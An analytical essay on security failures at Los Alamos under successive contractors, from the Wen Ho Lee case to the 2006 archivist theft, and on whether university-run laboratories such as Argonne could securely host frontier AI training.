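The University of California ran Los Alamos from 1943 until June 2006, according to Physics Today's *DOE fines LANL managers* (2007). The army controlled security during the war, guarding the site and censoring the mail, but Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall and David Greenglass still gave secrets to the Soviet Union. Blaming the university for those leaks would be unfair, but it had more responsibility for the failures that began to emerge in 1999.

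That year, a congressional committee reported that China had stolen secrets about seven American warheads. The Congressional Research Service's *China* describes how suspicions about one of them, the W88, led the FBI to investigate Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born scientist at Los Alamos. Prosecutors charged him with 59 counts of mishandling secrets but never with spying. He spent nine months in jail awaiting trial, mostly in solitary confinement. In September 2000 he pleaded guilty to one count, and the judge apologised for how the government had treated him.

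The prosecution was as bad as the worst cases of the China Initiative, but the security failure was real. Lee had moved weapons programs from the classified network to an unclassified one and copied them onto portable tapes, several of which investigators never found. Some of this went unnoticed for about five years.

In May 2000, as a wildfire approached the laboratory, staff discovered that two hard drives were missing from a vault. The drives held information for emergency teams that might have to disarm a nuclear weapon. Staff searched for about three weeks before the energy department heard they were missing. In June the drives turned up behind a photocopier, in an area that investigators had already searched. Nobody has publicly established who put them there.

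The next scandal concerned ordinary theft. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Operations at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2003) examined allegations that senior managers had covered up security breaches and theft. The press had reported that employees used government accounts to buy millions of dollars' worth of goods for themselves. The laboratory had also fired two of its investigators, whom the university later rehired. In April 2003 the department announced that it would open the contract to competition for the first time.

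In July 2004 the laboratory could not find two classified disks, and its director, Pete Nanos, stopped nearly all work. Some areas stayed closed for months. Investigators eventually concluded that the disks had never existed, though somebody had prepared bar codes for them and listed the disks in the inventory. The laboratory estimated the cost of the shutdown at $121 million, while the department's nuclear weapons agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), estimated it at about $370 million. The government cut the university's fee for the year by two thirds.

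The case resembles the missing vials in Texas, where poor records made it impossible to tell a theft from a mistake. An AI developer that lost track of how many copies of its weights existed might also have to stop a training run because it couldn't rule out theft.

### What the police found in 2006

On 17 October 2006, police in Los Alamos searched a home during a drug investigation and found a flash drive of classified documents and several hundred printed pages. An archivist who worked for a subcontractor had carried them out of a secure area in a backpack, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Los Alamos National Laboratory Contractor Pleads Guilty to Removing Classified Information*.

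In *Selected Controls over Classified Information at the Los Alamos National Laboratory*, Friedman, the energy department's inspector general, explained how this was possible. His staff interviewed more than 80 people. After the Lee case, the energy secretary had ordered the laboratories to make it physically impossible to move classified information onto unclassified devices. Seven years later, USB ports were still open in the archivist's vault and in many of the laboratory's 2,700 classified work areas. Staff had left computer racks unlocked so that people could restart machines. They had also given the archivist access to a printer that the job did not require and that colleagues could not hear over the noise in the room.

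The archivist was allowed in the vault, so guards and fences were little help. Blocking the computer ports would have been cheap, and an AI host would need to block its own even if all its staff had clearances.

The government proposed to fine the university $3 million, the largest such penalty it had ever assessed, and the university's successor $300,000, as Government Technology reported. The university objected that it was no longer in charge when the archivist took the files on 27 July, eight weeks after the handover. Diverse: Issues In Higher Education reported that investigators blamed the university for creating the weaknesses and its successor for doing nothing to correct them. The university accepted responsibility and settled for $2.8 million, according to NNSA (2007).

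### Academic culture or poor oversight?

Critics of the university argued that its scientists disliked rules and did not take secrecy seriously. Nanos made the same complaint in public during the 2004 shutdown, when he blamed staff members he called "cowboys". In 1999 a presidential panel led by former senator Warren Rudman wrote that the Department of Energy had combined "science at its best and security of secrets at its worst", according to AIP's *Science and Security at the Weapons Labs* (1999). The delay in reporting the missing hard drives also fits this explanation, since a scientist who expects colleagues to be honest will probably search for the drives before calling the FBI.

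But the panel criticised the department most harshly, calling it a "dysfunctional bureaucracy". It wanted Congress to put the weapons programme under a more independent agency, and Congress created NNSA, which began work in March 2000. The 2004 and 2006 failures both happened under NNSA. Friedman found that federal officials had not monitored the laboratory closely enough in the years before the 2006 theft. They had ordered the right precautions in 1999 but evidently had not checked that the laboratory took them.

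The department also had few ways to punish a contractor. GAO and others have criticised it since the late 1980s for not holding contractors to account, according to its own contracting guide. Congress did not give it the power to fine contractors for mishandling classified information until 1999.

Company-run sites have had serious failures as well. In July 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other peace activists cut through the fences at the Y-12 plant in Tennessee, which stores much of the country's weapons-grade uranium, and reached the outside wall of the storage building. A partnership between Babcock & Wilcox and Bechtel, two companies with long experience of government nuclear work, ran the plant.

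Academic culture probably made some of the problems at Los Alamos worse, especially the slow reporting. But any large organisation ends up with unlocked racks and open ports when security is inconvenient and nobody checks. Poor oversight therefore explains more of the failures, and a university could not fix it by hiring stricter managers.

### Did the new contractors do better?

The university lost sole control of Los Alamos in the competition that the department had promised in 2003. In December 2005 the government chose Los Alamos National Security (LANS), a partnership of the University of California with Bechtel, BWX Technologies and Washington Group International. LANS could earn up to about $79 million a year, roughly nine times the university's maximum fee in its last years as sole manager. The government hoped that companies with a financial incentive would manage the site more strictly.

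Reported security incidents at Los Alamos fell from 18 in 2005 to four in 2007, according to Government Executive's *Los Alamos National Lab improves information security* (2008), though GAO wanted more data before calling it a trend. The number can also fall because people report a smaller share of incidents.

GAO's inspections of the laboratory's computers were less encouraging. Its *Information Security* (2008) called for better protection of the unclassified network. The next year, a decade after the Lee case, GAO said the laboratory should keep an inventory of the files on its classified network and scan every connected system for weaknesses, according to Nextgov's *Los Alamos National Lab again under fire for weak computer security* (2009). GAO also suggested that NNSA review whether its local office had enough cybersecurity staff.

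The worst known security failure under LANS emerged in December 2012, when employees in Nevada noticed that a secret item containing nuclear material, supposedly shipped to them in 2007, had never arrived. NNSA (2015) fined LANS $192,500, a tiny fraction of the fee it could earn in a year. LANS's inquiry had concluded that theft was unlikely, based on the mistaken premise that guards had searched everyone leaving the building until August 2007. Those searches had stopped in April 2006, when the building moved to a lower security level. By that September, 39 people had access to the building. The item may have disappeared before LANS took over, but LANS was responsible for the wrong shipping papers and the flawed inquiry. NNSA still did not know what had happened to the item when it issued the fine.

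LANS lost the contract mainly over safety and management problems. In 2014 a drum of waste from Los Alamos burst in an underground repository after workers packed it with the wrong kind of cat litter, and NNSA cut LANS's fee for the year by about 90%.

Triad National Security took over in November 2018. Its members, Battelle, Texas A&M and the University of California, are all non-profit, although companies work for it as subcontractors. The government therefore returned to mostly academic management, which suggests it did not think universities were the main problem.

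Triad has had no public security scandal comparable to those of 1999 to 2006. That is mildly encouraging, but detailed security inspections of weapons laboratories are generally not public. In 2022 GAO found that NNSA and its contractors had not fully adopted basic practices for managing cyber risk, and that some contractors did not think they were responsible for checking subcontractors' security. These findings covered sites run by companies as well as universities. In July 2025 hackers also got into NNSA's own unclassified systems through a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software.

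The contractor changes are a poor test of the culture explanation. Most of the staff kept their jobs, so their habits could have persisted through both handovers, and the University of California was a partner each time. Rules and technology also improved everywhere over these years. Security at Los Alamos is probably better than it was in 2004, but there is little evidence that bringing in companies caused the improvement.

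None of these contractors could stop scientists from taking their knowledge elsewhere. In 2022 the intelligence company Strider identified at least 162 former Los Alamos researchers who had gone on to work in China. Many had been visitors or postdoctoral researchers, and most had probably done only unclassified work. But researchers who left an AI developer could likewise take algorithmic insights with them, even if the developer kept all its files secure.

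### Argonne and the Genesis Mission

Argonne is the best candidate for open frontier development under a university contract, because the energy department plans to put Solstice, its largest AI computer, there. A company wholly owned by the University of Chicago has run the laboratory since 2006, and the university's president, Paul Alivisatos, chairs the company's board of governors. In July 2026 the department renewed the contract for five years from 1 October, according to the University of Chicago's *Department of Energy extends contract with UChicago Argonne, LLC*.

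The laboratory has about 3,800 employees and publishes some 1,700 papers a year. Nearly 8,000 outside researchers use its facilities annually. It also shares senior people with the university. According to UChicago News, for example, Rick Stevens is both a computer science professor at Chicago and the associate laboratory director responsible for computing. This is much closer to academic life than the arrangements at Los Alamos, but having so many visitors would make a secret project harder to protect.

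Solstice is part of the Genesis Mission, which the White House announced in November 2025. The energy department leads the programme, which aims to use AI to double the productivity of American science within a decade (Zhang, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, 2026). Universities led 168 of the first 278 projects, while national laboratories led 87 (TechNews, 2026). By October the programme had 297 projects (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards*, 2026).

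Leading a research project does not give a team control of the computer it uses. In October the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility held an event that offered the winning teams computing time and technical advice to help them connect their work to the Genesis platform. This is a sensible way to help hundreds of groups use AI in their research, but a frontier training run would leave most of them waiting for computing time.

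### Could Argonne train a secret model?

Nobody has announced a plan to train a secret frontier model at Argonne. The department says Solstice and Equinox will train frontier models "for open science", and Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne expands nation’s AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships* describes the laboratory's computing facility as dedicated to open science. That description does not commit anyone to publishing the weights, but it suggests that the managers expect many users and published results. A secure enclave would make both harder.

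Secret work may be allowed. The energy department normally lets researchers use its shared facilities for free if they intend to publish, and charges them the full cost if they want to keep the results private. It is unclear whether this policy will apply to Solstice, where Nvidia and Oracle are partners. If it did, a training run the size of Grok 4's might cost several hundred million dollars. That would pay for computing time and some confidentiality, but not for the isolated building and screened staff that a frontier model needs.

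The executive order behind the Genesis Mission requires the Department of Energy to vet outside users and follow the rules on classified information and exports. The government can also classify a model it pays for. So the department could order a secret project at one of its laboratories, and the university running it would have little power to object.

A weapons laboratory would be a more natural place for it. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, and the laboratory later moved the machine to a classified network. This is the closest precedent for a university-linked laboratory keeping frontier weights secret, although Los Alamos was using a finished model rather than developing one.

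The weapons laboratories have less computing power than a frontier developer, but more than any campus. El Capitan, at Livermore, has about 44,000 AMD chips, each roughly as fast as an H100 at the arithmetic used in training. At 35% utilisation, it could repeat Grok 4's training run in about a year if it did nothing else. NNSA bought it to simulate nuclear weapons and is unlikely to give it up for that long. Los Alamos is getting two machines, Mission and Vision, with a newer generation of Nvidia chips, according to NNSA (2026).

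### What would the university decide?

A university that runs a national laboratory mainly contributes people and management. It helps recruit scientists, who may prefer an employer with academic connections, and it can offer some of them joint appointments. It proposes the director, though the department must approve the choice. It also largely decides how the laboratory organises its research and rewards good work. An AI project would benefit from all of this, particularly if it could offer researchers a university post alongside their secret work.

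The Department of Energy keeps the decisions that matter most for a dangerous model. Its contract with the University of California for the Berkeley laboratory requires the university to carry out the missions the department assigns. At a laboratory that trained a frontier model, federal officials would presumably decide whether to build it, who could use it and whether to publish it. If the university thought the model was unsafe, its managers could advise the department against continuing, but the department also pays the university's fee.

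The department can also rewrite the security rules. In August 2026 it removed requirements it considered outdated or duplicative from the directives that govern its laboratories. Edwards (2026), in *DOE Updates National Lab Operating Directives*, reports that the department said this would not weaken security. Removing them might improve security, because Friedman found that conflicting policies had contributed to the confusion at Los Alamos. But a university that had agreed to host a model under strict rules could be working under looser ones a few years later.

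The university would know more about the project than a landlord like the University of Michigan would, because employees of the university's own company would run the laboratory. Those with clearances could see the work, and some could report to a small cleared committee at the university, as happened at Willow Run.

The university's strongest option would be to give up the contract. This would be much easier than closing a frontier project on campus, because the staff, computers and weights would all stay where they were under a new contractor. For the same reason, threatening to leave would give the university little influence over the model.
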